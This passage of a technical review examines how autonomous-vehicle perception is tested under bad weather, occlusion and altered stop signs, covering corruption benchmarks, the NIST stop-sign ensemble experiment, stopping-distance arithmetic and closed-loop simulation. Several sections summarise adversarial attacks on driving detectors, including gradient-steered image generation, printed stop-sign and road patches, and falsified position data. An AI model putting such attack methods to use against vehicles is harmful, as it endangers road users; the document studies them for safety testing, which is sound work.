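The team calls all ten "occlusions", including radar noise, which doesn't block anything. Users can download the camera images (310 GB) but have to run scripts to degrade the radar and lidar data.

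The settings are unevenly spaced in severity. Kumar and colleagues compared clean and degraded images using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The three levels of dirt reduced the index by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88. The first two levels of water reduced it by 0.28 and 0.29, so they are nearly the same test. An opacity of 0.3 is also far harsher for dirt than for water. They checked by eye that the effects looked natural.

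Three models tested on the dataset lost 28%, 15% and 14% of their clean scores, but these results are of limited use because the table doesn't name the degradation or its level, so other groups can't repeat the comparison. A separate study by the team, *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025), is more informative. It tests one detector, BEVFusion, with soiled camera images and with thinned lidar data. In the lidar-only test, 90% of the points were missing.

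| Sensors in use | Clean mAP (%) | Degraded sensor | Degraded mAP (%) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | Camera | 20.9 | 41% |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | Lidar | 34.1 | 47% |
| Both | 68.5 | Camera | 65.7 | 4% |
| Both | 68.5 | Lidar | 50.1 | 27% |

Soiling that lowers a camera-only score by two fifths lowers the score by just 4% when a clean lidar is working alongside the camera. Camera-only results can therefore greatly overstate the harm to a car with several sensors. This applies to objects with a distinctive shape, such as cars and pedestrians, but not to reading a stop sign, where the car depends mainly on its cameras.

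The lidar test also deletes points at random, removing near and distant ones at the same rate, whereas real fog removes distant points first because it weakens the laser pulse on the way out and again on the way back. A detector that works after losing half its points at random might still miss everything beyond 40 metres in fog.

### DRIVE-C

Aher (2026) built *DRIVE-C* from video rather than single images. He recorded drives in Michigan on two days in April 2026 with an action camera behind the windscreen, and chose ten clips of 128 frames each. That is about 43 seconds of clean footage in all, with three clips from night drives. He then applied 12 corruptions to each clip:

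- fog, rain, snow and glare
- motion blur, poor focus, lens occlusion and low light
- sensor noise, overexposure, underexposure and JPEG compression

Each corruption is applied at five severities (0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), for a total of 600 corrupted clips. Aher adapted the effects from Hendrycks and Dietterich and stored the settings for every clip so that others can recreate it. No clip combines two corruptions, although rain on a real drive often wets the lens too.

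DRIVE-C provides a "Global Sensor Health Index", which is 1 for a perfect image and approaches 0 as the image gets worse. For a single corruption of severity s, the index is (1 − s)^w, where w is a weight for that type of corruption. The companion paper, *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026), gives a weight of 1.84 for lens occlusion and 0.76 for compression. At severity 0.35, the index is 0.45 for the occluded lens and 0.72 for the compressed image. DRIVE-C has no bounding boxes around cars or people, so a tester must label the footage before calculating a detector's mAP on it.

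Aher chose these weights by judgement, and his own detector tests fit them poorly. The companion paper applies 12 similar degradations to images from KITTI, an older driving dataset, and counts a detector as failing when it loses 20% of its score on clean images. Glare has the second-highest weight, but the detector did not fail under glare at any severity. It also did not fail under poor focus, vignetting, noise or exposure shifts. The proposed health monitor raised an alarm for all 12 degradations, including these five. Its alarms came an average of 0.47 severity units before a failure, therefore, partly because they are easily triggered.

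The only published results for DRIVE-C are for a baseline network that predicts the index from the video. Its predictions correlate weakly with the calculated values (0.339). The correlation is strong for underexposure (0.77) but slightly negative for sensor noise (−0.16). On clean clips, where the correct answer is 1, the average prediction is 0.38, and two night clips score below 0.2. The companion paper classes anything below 0.6 as critical, so a car using this network could treat clean video as critical.

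Aher wrote in May 2026 that no publication had yet used DRIVE-C, and none appears to have done so by early December. The dataset's matched clips could be useful for checking whether a detector's output flickers as an image gets worse. But it has only ten short scenes, all from one state, so it is little help in estimating how often flickering happens on other roads.

### Synthetic weather against real weather

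*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct check on this kind of benchmark. It evaluates many segmentation models trained on the clear streets of Cityscapes, both on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at middle severity and on images of real bad weather from ACDC. If the synthetic test is a good substitute for the real one, models that do well on one should do well on the other.

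| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. That conclusion seems too strong. A correlation of 0.759 accounts for about 58% of the variation between models, and part of the correlation probably arises because better models do better on any images. For fog, the share of variation accounted for is only 12%. Synthetic frost, an icy texture laid over the picture, predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does.

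The fog in this test doesn't vary with distance, so the weak result isn't evidence against the Koschmieder model. The brightness corruption makes the picture lighter or darker but adds no headlights or street lamps, so it shouldn't be expected to represent night. Even the strong result for snow applies only to the ranking of models, so a tester who finds that a model loses 10 points in synthetic snow still doesn't know how many it would lose in a real snowstorm.

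### Weather from image generators

Generative models can add details that simple filters leave out, such as reflections on a wet road. In January 2025, Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded generative edits from their tests because the edits looked unrealistic. Newer tools produce far more realistic edits. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues used four image generators and two conventional filter libraries to make fog, rain, snow and night versions of 40 clear-day ACDC images. Three AI models then judged whether each result was convincing and whether the rest of the scene was unchanged.

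The judges accepted 94.8% of the images from the best generator, Alibaba's Qwen, and 26.3% of those from the better of the two filter libraries. They accepted more than 60% of each library's fog images, but only 3% of one library's snow images. They also accepted 93.3% of real rain images and 91.7% of real snow images, about the same as for Qwen's versions.

That near tie is weaker evidence than it looks. No people judged the images, and the judges saw each synthetic image next to its original but each real image alone, so the test differed between the two groups. The judges also disagreed. Google's Gemini accepted 99.4% of the real images but only 43.8% of the synthetic ones, which suggests that it detected flaws the other two missed.

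Generators sometimes change the content of a scene, which filters almost never do, and this is the more serious problem for testing. Altered content was the only reason for two thirds of the judges' rejections of Qwen images. If a generator adds snow and also removes a cyclist, the old label still marks the cyclist, so the tester will wrongly record a missed detection.

### Searching for failures with a diffusion model

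One way to keep an image's label correct is to prevent the generator from changing the labelled object. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) did this in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, a project led by MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. They also used the generator to search for surroundings in which a detector fails, rather than only adding weather. NIST's cybersecurity centre plans to use generative AI for a similar purpose.

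The method starts with a photograph of a car. A segmentation model outlines the car, and the software inverts the outline to select the background. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then repaints the background to match a written prompt, such as an autumn scene with yellow leaves and foggy skies. It generates images by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps, so different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

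Zarei and colleagues steer this process with the detector's loss, a number that grows as the detector gets the object's type or position more wrong. At each step they work out how a small change in the noise would change the loss, and move the noise in the direction that raises it:

ε(new) = ε + α × (∂L/∂z) × (∂z/∂ε)

Here ε is the noise, z is the partly finished image in the generator's internal form, L is the detector's loss, and α sets the step size. The first fraction is the effect of the image on the loss, and the second is the effect of the noise on the image. Their product is the effect of the noise on the loss. Training a detector uses the same kind of calculation with a minus sign, to reduce the loss.

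The calculation requires access to the detector's internals, which outsiders don't have for a commercial car. They can run the search on an open model and try the resulting images on other systems, but the images may not cause errors there. The images also fall between difficult and adversarial conditions. Fog and autumn leaves are natural, but the software selected this arrangement because it causes an error.

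Zarei and colleagues report that 6.58% of the generated images caused a failure, meaning the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong label or reported something that wasn't there. They don't state how many images they tested, but their similarity table includes 76, and 5 out of 76 is 6.58%. If the percentage refers to those images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 15%. All 76 come from one photograph of one car, so the interval doesn't account for how the rate would vary with other vehicles.

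Other figures in the paper don't fit that reading well. The team wrote captions for 81 failing car images. At a failure rate of 6.58%, that would imply more than 1,200 generated images and an interval of roughly 5% to 8%. In the table of 76 images, the lowest confidence for a correct detection of the car is 0.58. Unless the table leaves out missed cars, the detector found the car every time, and any failures among those images were detections of objects that weren't there.

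Five failures show that the method can find some, and even one could help an engineer who wants to know what confuses a detector. But five are too few to rank the ten or so conditions in the prompts. They also can't show that the steering works, because Zarei and colleagues give no failure rate for images made without it. If plain Stable Diffusion had produced two failures in 76, the difference could easily be chance. The 6.58% failure rate also doesn't estimate how often cars fail on the road, because the scenes were picked for being unusual.

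The team also had GPT-4o explain the failures using heat maps of the detector's attention. Its evidence for real errors was usually plausible, but it also reported errors in most images that had none. For car images with no failure, the true-negative rate was only 17%.

### Could the scenes occur?

Zarei and colleagues argue that the failing images are realistic because they do not differ significantly from the other generated images on four similarity measures. But this only compares generated images with each other, and both groups could be equally unrealistic. If only five images failed, the comparison could also detect only very large differences.

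The measures are unsuitable in any case, because each one scores how closely a generated image matches the original photograph. A genuine photograph of the same model of car on another street would score as very different, while a copy of the original with the car floating a metre above the road might score as quite similar. Two of the columns also appear to be swapped, since the values listed as mean squared error look like signal-to-noise ratios.

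The generator is not allowed to change the car, so the car doesn't match the conditions around it. In real fog with a density of 0.03 per metre, a car 40 metres away would keep only 30% of its original signal, but in the generated image it stays as crisp as in the original photograph while the road around it turns grey. In night scenes, it keeps its daytime lighting. The label is still correct, but no camera would record such an image, and the detector may be reacting to the mismatch. Zarei and colleagues also mention uneven road markings and unnatural text or objects in some images.

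To test whether the failures persisted, they changed the car's colour, changed the season and turned an image into a short video. The failures did persist, which makes it less likely that a few chance pixels caused them. But a second generator made the video from the failing image, so anything unrealistic in that image carried over to the video. Real photographs would be better evidence. For example, the team observed that the detector tended to label a car as a truck when the road showed behind its roof, and a tester could check this by photographing a car parked on a slope.

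## The NIST stop-sign experiment

At NIST, Vassilev and colleagues drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, in many kinds of weather and with various obstructions. For each run, they checked whether five detectors had recognised the sign while the car could still stop in front of it. Benchmarks made from degraded images measure how far a detector's score falls, but not whether a car would still have room to stop.

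### How much road a stop takes

The stopping distance is the sum of two parts, the distance the car covers before it starts braking and the distance it covers while braking:

reaction distance = speed × reaction time ÷ 3.6

braking distance = speed² ÷ (250 × friction)

Speed is in km/h, time in seconds and distance in metres. Dividing by 3.6 converts km/h to metres per second, and 250 is a rounded constant that combines the same conversion with gravity. Friction measures the tyres' grip. Vassilev and colleagues give values of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt.

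At 30 mph (about 48.3 km/h), the car travels 13.4 metres during a one-second reaction time before it brakes. On dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.75, it needs another 12.4 metres to stop, for a total of 25.8 metres. On wet asphalt, with a coefficient of 0.25, the braking distance triples to 37.3 metres and the total rises to 50.7 metres.

A human driver typically takes one second to react. Each extra tenth of a second adds 1.3 metres to the stopping distance, so a car that took two seconds to react would need 39 metres to stop on the dry road.

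The formula assumes that the tyres use all the available grip. On dry asphalt, that means decelerating at about 7 m/s², which is emergency braking, although the paper describes the stop as comfortable. At a gentler 3 m/s², the whole stop would take about 43 metres. The 25.8 metres is therefore close to the shortest distance in which the car can stop, and a careful driver would start braking earlier.

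### Five detectors and their average

All five detectors were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which stop signs are one of 80 labelled classes. YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 find and label objects in a single pass over the image. DETR50 and DETR101 are built around a transformer and differ in the size of the network that first processes the image. RT-DETR is a faster model with a related design.

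Vassilev and colleagues took each detector's confidence that an image showed a stop sign and set any score below 0.20 to zero. For each image, they then calculated the mean of the five scores and their standard deviation, or spread. The five detectors as a group count as having recognised the sign when the mean is at least 0.75. The invented scores below show how this works.

| Situation | Five scores | Mean | Spread | Recognised? |
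|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.05 | Yes |
| One detector misses | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0 | 0.76 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Two detectors miss | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0, 0 | 0.54 | 0.44 | No |
| All five miss | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| No sign on the road | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | No, correctly |

The threshold is strict because if two of the five detectors miss the sign, the mean confidence can't exceed 0.60. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured the effect of stricter agreement rules on five other detectors, using 2,000 images from CARLA, the simulator that NIST used. The group's mAP was 56.3% when a detection by any one model was enough and 41.0% when all five had to agree, while the best model alone scored 58.8%. A failure of the NIST group therefore doesn't mean that a car using one of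 its five detectors would have missed the sign.

### Why measure disagreement

A single detector's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right, and the NIST team has long wanted something better. Its 2023 workshop slides separate two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from random effects, such as sensor noise, and the other from gaps in what the model has learned, such as never having seen a vandalised sign. NIST listed three ways to estimate uncertainty:

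- A network can output a range for an object's position instead of a single value.
- One network can process the same image about 50 times with random parts switched off, and the tester measures how much its answers vary.
- Many networks, about 200 in the slides, can learn from different random starting points, and the tester compares their answers.

The last method is called a deep ensemble. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), it is the de facto gold standard, although its advantage shrinks once the individual networks' confidence scores are well calibrated.

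Vassilev and colleagues used a version that takes less work, with five ready-made networks of different designs, and they call the spread a heuristic stand-in for uncertainty. But a score of 0.8 may mean different things in different designs. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on clear daytime images and tested them on real bad weather from ACDC. For three YOLO models, the average gap between confidence and correctness stayed below 3 percentage points in every condition. For DETR it was 44 points in clear weather and 58 at night. Their DETR was a weak detector even on clear days, so NIST's copies are probably better calibrated, but a plain average still gives all five scores equal weight.

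### The safety quadrant

The NIST team plots the mean against the car's distance from the sign and draws two lines, one at the stopping distance and one at a mean of 0.75. The "safety quadrant" is the part of the graph where the car is farther away than its stopping distance and the mean is at least 0.75. A pass requires the mean to enter this quadrant.

The mean must then stay at or above 0.75, because the planner might abandon the stop if the mean drops lower. Ideally, it never falls at all as the car approaches.

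The line is at 25.55 metres in the simulated runs and 25.84 metres in the worked example. The difference is probably because the distances in the results are mostly 3 metres apart, and 25.55 is one of them.

In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) at Virginia Tech developed a related measure, the farthest distance at which a detector still has a chosen probability of producing a good enough detection. They score each detection by multiplying its confidence by how well the box fits the object. They look at how one detector's output varies between neighbouring frames, while the NIST spread compares different detectors on the same frame.

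The images come from a closed test road, where a car with sensors approached a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian in clear weather and artificial rain. On a rainy night, the best of five detectors found the sedan out to an average of 37 metres across many threshold settings, and the worst averaged under 4 metres. By NIST's formula, both distances are too short for a car to stop from 30 miles per hour on a wet road. The averages include some very strict settings, so a car with looser ones would react from farther away. Engineers can also use a result in metres, unlike a pass or fail, to work out how much the car has to slow down.

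### The simulated runs

In every run the car drives straight ahead at a constant speed. It doesn't brake when the detectors recognise the sign, so the test is open-loop even though it takes place in a simulator.

The first set of runs varied five weather settings at three levels each. Cloud, rain and fog were at zero, one third or two thirds of CARLA's maximum. The sun stood in one of three compass directions, at 57 or 23 degrees above the horizon or 10 degrees below it. The team ran each of the 243 weather combinations with four scenes, for a total of 972 runs. The scenes were a clear view of the sign, an ambulance covering a little of it, an ambulance covering more of it, and a fire engine parked behind it. The paper classes the fire engine as "high" occlusion, although it camouflages the sign rather than covering it.

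Fog and the height of the sun had the largest effects. YOLOv8's confidence fell as the fog thickened in all four scenes, and the spread in its confidence was greatest in thick fog at night. Because the spread comes from a single detector, it presumably measures variation between runs rather than disagreement between detectors.

Results on real images match the NIST results for darkness but not for fog. Mahin and colleagues found that their five detectors lost between 50% and 63% of their clear-weather mAP at night, but at most 3% in fog. The two fog results may not conflict, because CARLA sets fog as a percentage with no stated visibility in metres, and the real fog may have been thinner. Mahin's detectors were also detecting vehicles and people, which are mostly larger than a sign.

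The second set has 1,056 runs. Vassilev and colleagues extended the weather to CARLA's full range and added more obstructions, such as a tree and a pedestrian, and several altered signs. They could no longer test every combination. The fog values they quote are multiples of one seventh, which implies eight levels. At that resolution, testing all five settings with twelve kinds of obstruction or alteration would have taken 393,216 runs. They suggest random sampling for future work, or a search that concentrates on the conditions that cause trouble.

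The paper describes eight failures in detail but doesn't give the number of runs that passed, saying only that a "significant portion" showed robust performance. Even a full count wouldn't give a failure rate for real roads, because the runs cover the weather settings in regular steps, which makes thick fog more common in the experiment than in any city.

### Eight failures

| Run | Scene | Mean at 25.55 m | Mean stays above 0.75 from |
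|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Ambulance, clear day | 0 | Just under 13.55 m |
| 325 | Ambulance, heavy rain at night | Near 0 | About 12.5 m |
| 330 | Ambulance, heavy rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 689 | Ambulance, rain and fog at night | Near 0 | 11–12 m |
| 156 | Tree, maximum rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | About 8 m |
| 438 | Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| 690 | Altered sign, sun at −10° | 0.40 | About 8 m |
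| 842 | Altered sign, thick fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In run 117 the weather is good and an ambulance covers part of the sign. None of the detectors gives a usable score at the stopping distance, and the mean score exceeds 0.75 only when the car is within 13.55 metres of the sign. At 30 miles per hour the car travels 13.4 metres during its one-second reaction time, so it would reach the sign at almost full speed.

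Run 325 keeps the same ambulance but adds heavy rain and darkness. The mean rises to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, falls to 0.55 three metres later and then recovers. The car covers those three metres in less than a quarter of a second. A planner with a braking threshold of 0.60 would have started to react before the mean dropped below the threshold again.

Vassilev and colleagues present the four ambulance runs as evidence that bad weather makes an obstruction worse, but rain, fog and darkness together delay recognition by only about two metres compared with the clear day. The ambulance probably hides too much of the sign for the weather to matter much until the car is about 13 metres away. Run 156 also suggests that the weather matters less than the obstruction. It has the heaviest rain CARLA can draw, but the mean at the stopping distance is 0.70, far higher than on the clear day with the ambulance.

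A mean of 0.70 also requires scores from at least four of the five detectors, because three could contribute no more than 0.60. Run 156 therefore falls 0.05 short at the stopping distance, on a threshold the team chose for this experiment. A lower threshold would let more runs pass, but the experiment cannot measure how many false alarms it would add, because every run contains a stop sign. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a confidence threshold set on clear days missed between 28% and 36% of objects in real night images. Lowering the threshold enough to reach the target miss rate of 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

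Run 438 has clear weather, a high sun and nothing in front of the sign, but the sign has a different contrast, texture and colour. The mean is about 0.65 from 43.55 to 34.55 metres, so at least four detectors have found the sign. It drops to 0.15 by 31.55 metres. It is 0.40 at the stopping distance, then rises to 0.70, falls to 0.42 at 16.55 metres, and settles only at about 8 metres. With an ordinary sign in similar weather, the mean rises steadily and passes 0.75 well before the stopping distance.

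The description of the altered sign could refer to either the substitute low-resolution sign on the team's list or a pattern designed to fool a detector. Run 438 is therefore weak evidence about deliberate attacks, and a pattern tuned to these five detectors might disrupt them more. Run 690 uses an altered sign with a much lower sun, and its mean dips at similar distances, which suggests that the dips come more from how the simulator draws the sign at those distances than from the light.

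In run 842, fog at 71% of the maximum and a low sun remove even the early detections. The mean is about 0.02 from 43.55 metres down to the stopping distance and reaches 0.75 only at 11 or 12 metres. The 0.02 must be a rough reading or an average over several images, because a single score that passes the 0.20 cut-off would bring the mean to at least 0.04.

### Two drives with a real car

The team also drove a test vehicle towards a real stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. A human was in control both times. The vehicle carried lidar and radar, but the analysis used only the camera.

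On the first drive, at 10 miles per hour, the mean passed 0.75 at about 28 metres and stayed high until about 12 metres. It fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres, but was back above 0.75 by 7 metres. The stopping distance at that speed is about 6 metres, so the group recognised the sign again just in time to stop. The drive still counts as a failure because the mean dropped after entering the safety quadrant. No other failure described in the paper met the first rule and then broke the second.

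How dangerous the drop was depends on the rest of the car. The driver had slowed to about 5 miles per hour, a speed at which a car can stop in less than 3 metres. The drop lasted roughly one to two seconds. Most driving software tracks objects from one frame to the next, and a tracker that could retain a fixed sign for two seconds would not have lost it during the drop. NIST scored each image separately, without tracking.

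The results were worse on the second drive, at 25 miles per hour. The mean was zero from 39 metres down to the stopping distance, about 19 metres at that speed, and did not pass 0.75 until just before 13 metres. A car that started to react there would have had less than 2 metres left to brake after its one-second delay, and would have passed the sign at about 22 miles per hour.

The higher speed may not have caused the later recognition. There was only one drive at each speed, and a small change in where the person stood could have had the same effect.

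### Five detectors wrong together

On the second drive, the spread was also close to zero from 39 to 19 metres. The five detectors agreed, but all of them missed the sign. Anyone who used the spread to measure uncertainty would have concluded that the car was safe.

This is partly because scores can't go below zero, so the spread must be small when the mean is very low. Among five detectors, the largest possible spread is 0.10 when the mean is 0.05, but almost 0.5 when the mean is near 0.5. The spread is therefore usually widest in the middle of an approach, when only some detectors have found the sign, and narrow when all or none have.

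Vassilev and colleagues recognise the problem and call a low mean with a low spread a sign of "systemic failure". A tester can apply that label because the tester knows that the stop sign is there. The car's five detectors would give the same zeros on an empty road, so the car needs other information to tell the two situations apart, such as a map, or software that detects an ambulance standing where a sign could be.

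Detectors also share errors more often than they would if they failed independently. If five detectors each missed one object in five independently, all five would miss about one object in 3,000. Nagao and Machida found that YOLOv8n alone was wrong on 19% of objects, and that all five of their detectors were wrong together on about 4%, or one in 23. Detectors of similar design shared the most errors. In pairs of YOLO models, at least one was right for about 85% of objects, compared with 93% for the best mixed pair. NIST's group has two YOLO models and three relatives of DETR, all trained on the same photographs, so adding more models of these types trained on those photographs would probably help little.

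Work on ensembles in other fields has found the same weakness. *Position* (2025) tests uncertainty methods on artificial data and shows that deep ensembles underestimate uncertainty when their members share a systematic bias. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on models for engineering design, explains that measuring disagreement between networks involves no comparison with the training data. Disagreement reveals an unfamiliar input only if the networks happen to respond to it differently, and users have to check whether they do.

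A wide spread is more informative than a narrow one. *AdROD* (2026), a study of attacks on driving detectors, uses disagreement among an ensemble's members as a warning because they disagreed more about real objects under attack than about ordinary false alarms. This warning would not have helped at 31.55 metres in run 438, where the spread narrowed as the mean collapsed.

### Ready-made models and simulated pictures

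The five detectors were trained on COCO and are not driving software. Vassilev and colleagues compare this training to what people know about the world before they go to driving school. Using the same training data for all five makes them easier to compare, but a company that trains on millions of road images, and adds lidar and a map, could get very different results. The distances in the table are therefore not reliable evidence about any car on sale. They also apply only to stop signs, and other things a car has to stop for, such as a child stepping off the kerb, can move.

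CARLA also introduces errors. According to the paper, its images are not photorealistic, its weather is much simplified and its cameras record no motion blur, even at high speed. The missing blur makes the task too easy, while the artificial look may make it too hard for detectors trained on photographs. The steady result in clear weather suggests that the artificial look has little effect in those conditions, but the effect could be larger in fog or rain.

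The paper describes run 690 as severe glare, with the sun directly ahead of the car, but lists the sun's height as 10 degrees below the horizon, the same value it uses for night in run 325. Either the number is wrong or the simulator produced glare that could not occur on a real road.

The two real drives show that sudden drops and shared misses also happen with real images. They don't show how well CARLA matches reality, because no simulated run recreates them. The simulated car always travels at 30 miles per hour, and none of the eight published failures has a pedestrian in front of the sign. To measure the gap, the team would have to rebuild both drives in CARLA, with the person in the same place, and compare the curves.

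### Rain, graded as a dry road

Of the 972 runs in the first set, 648 have simulated rain and puddles, but the team used the dry stopping distance of 25.55 metres for all of them. The team's own formula gives a wet stopping distance of up to 50.7 metres.

The eight published verdicts would stay the same, since those runs already fail on a dry road. In run 325 the car recognises the sign about 13 metres too late by the dry figure and 38 metres too late by the wet one. Any rainy run in which the mean first reached 0.75 between 50.7 and 25.55 metres would change from a pass to a failure, and there could be many of them. At 50.7 metres a sign covers only about a quarter as many pixels as at 25.55, so it is much harder to recognise even without rain on the lens.

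A friction coefficient of 0.25 is a pessimistic choice for a wet road. The stop takes 32 metres at 0.5 and 29 metres at 0.6, the top of the quoted range, but both are still longer than the distance the team used. A car could also slow down. At 20 miles per hour, it can stop in time if it recognises the sign at 25.55 metres, even with a coefficient of 0.25. That speed limit would be simple to write into an operational design domain.

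The farthest reading the paper quotes for a simulated run is 43.55 metres, so testing against the full wet distance may need a longer approach. An outside group could use the team's code, NIST_AV_AI, to start the rainy runs farther back, apply the wet distance and publish how many pass.

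## Simulators and test tracks for the whole vehicle

NIST's simulated car held its speed whatever the detectors reported, so none of its runs could end in a stop or a crash. In a closed-loop test, where the car responds to what its detectors report, an error can have a smaller or larger effect than one would expect from the detector's score. A car that misses a stop sign may still stop because the vehicle ahead has stopped, while a half-second miss may cause a collision if it comes just as the car has to start braking.

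Errors can also build up. If the software steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from a position that no recorded drive contains, and the software may handle that image worse than the last. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop scores can't measure these accumulating errors, interaction between road users, or recovery from a mistake.

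### One cycle of a simulator

A simulator tracks everything in its world, including the position and speed of each vehicle. Suppose the car under test is 30 metres from a stop sign, travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), and the simulator runs ten cycles a second. The simulator starts a cycle by drawing what the car's cameras would see from that spot and calculating the lidar points. The driving software receives this data as if it came from real sensors, finds the sign, and returns a command for the steering, accelerator and brake.

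A model of the car's mechanics then calculates the effect of that command over the next tenth of a second. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it slows to 13.0 m/s and moves about 1.3 metres. The simulator moves the other road users, checks for collisions and broken traffic rules, and draws the next images from 28.7 metres away. If the software misses the sign, the car stays at full speed. The next images come from almost the same place as if it had braked, but the difference between the two cases grows with every cycle.

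Several of these steps are less realistic than they look. CARLA's weather settings change only the camera images, so a car in a simulated storm grips the road as if it were dry unless the tester lowers the grip separately. CARLA benchmarks also normally pause the simulation while the driving software computes. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that one large driving model, SimLingo, took 727 milliseconds per frame, in which time a real car at 30 mph would travel almost 10 metres.

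### Time-to-collision

Crashes are fairly rare even in simulators, so testers also measure how close a car came to one. One such measure, time-to-collision, is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a time-to-collision of 2 seconds.

That is just enough to stop for a stationary obstacle. With a one-second reaction time and emergency braking at 7 m/s², the car covers 10 metres before it brakes and 7 while braking, and stops about 3 metres short of the obstacle. If perception misses the obstacle for half a second, the car begins to react at a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds and hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h.

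Time-to-collision does not capture some dangers. When a car follows 2 metres behind another at the same speed, the gap isn't closing, so there is no time-to-collision, but the following car could not stop in time if the leader braked hard.

In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, falsified data about the position of a stopped car caused delays of this kind. In 4 of 10 cases, the victim vehicle's decision to brake came later, with less than 1.5 seconds left instead of 2.6. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second, or about 60 centimetres, to go. The ten cases show that the attack can work, but the true share of delayed decisions could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

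### When a missed sign does no harm

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published attacks on stop signs in closed loop. They printed the altered signs, filmed them along the driving direction from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance bands. They then ran a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, deleting the sign from its detections to match the measured rates. The car made ten approaches at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 mph and never crossed the stop line.

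The same attacks had success rates of up to 71.2% at model level. They failed at system level because the car's tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached its braking distance. Under one attack, a detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from it, and the car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph. *SoK* (2022) describes a similar result, in which a detector missed the sign at close range but the tracker retained it.

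The 71.2% is also a poor measure of the sticker's effect. It is the average miss rate over the nine bands, and the detector, YOLOv2, missed even the unaltered sign in every frame from beyond 20 metres. Without the sticker, the average is 66.4%.

The zero is also open to doubt because the team deleted detections at random, one frame at a time, so the misses were scattered. In several NIST runs, the detectors lost the sign for many metres in a row, and a tracker copes much less well with one long gap than with scattered misses. A tracker also doesn't defend against every attack. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for how large the sign looks from each distance and where the car has to brake, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

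Other parts of the car can also stop an attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three complete driving programs in CARLA against printed patches on the road. Patches meant to halt the car worked on all three. Patches meant to steer it out of its lane changed the path that the recognition model predicted, but two of the programs stayed in lane. Those two programs have rules that switch to the direction of the next GPS route point when the model's path strays too far from it, and the controllers that turn a path into steering commands can also dampen an error. With the rules switched off, one of the two left its lane and the other did not.

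Wong and colleagues ran this as a case study at two places in one simulated town, so it gives no general success rate. But it makes model-level steering results hard to interpret, because the model was fooled just as badly in runs where the car drove normally.

### Crash rates from inserted errors

Fog and stickers both cause errors in the list of objects that the planner receives, so a tester can insert such errors directly without simulating fog or stickers. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, where the car had to choose a gap in the cross traffic. In 8,695 runs, the car's perception had only ordinary sensor noise. In the rest, the software also inserted one of six kinds of error between perception and planning.

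The inserted errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. About 1% of the runs without inserted errors and 4% of the runs with them ended in a collision, as calculated from the reported odds.

| Inserted error | What the planner receives | Odds of collision, relative to ordinary runs | Runs ending in a crash (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A real car is absent | 5.20 | 6% |
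| Blind region | Nothing from part of the view | 4.92 | 6% |
| Angular drift | Cars at the wrong angle | 2.52 | 3% |
| Phantom | A car that isn't there | 2.23 | 3% |
| Latency | Out-of-date positions | 1.81 | 2% |
| Linear drift | Cars shifted in position | 1.46 (could be chance) | 2% |

Phantom cars more than doubled the odds of a crash, so a detector that reports too much isn't a safe choice here either. The planner times its arrival to fit a gap, and a phantom car can presumably push it into a worse one. The ranking is specific to this junction and to a deliberately simple planner. The researchers also chose how often each error occurred, so the results don't measure how often fog or stickers would cause crashes.

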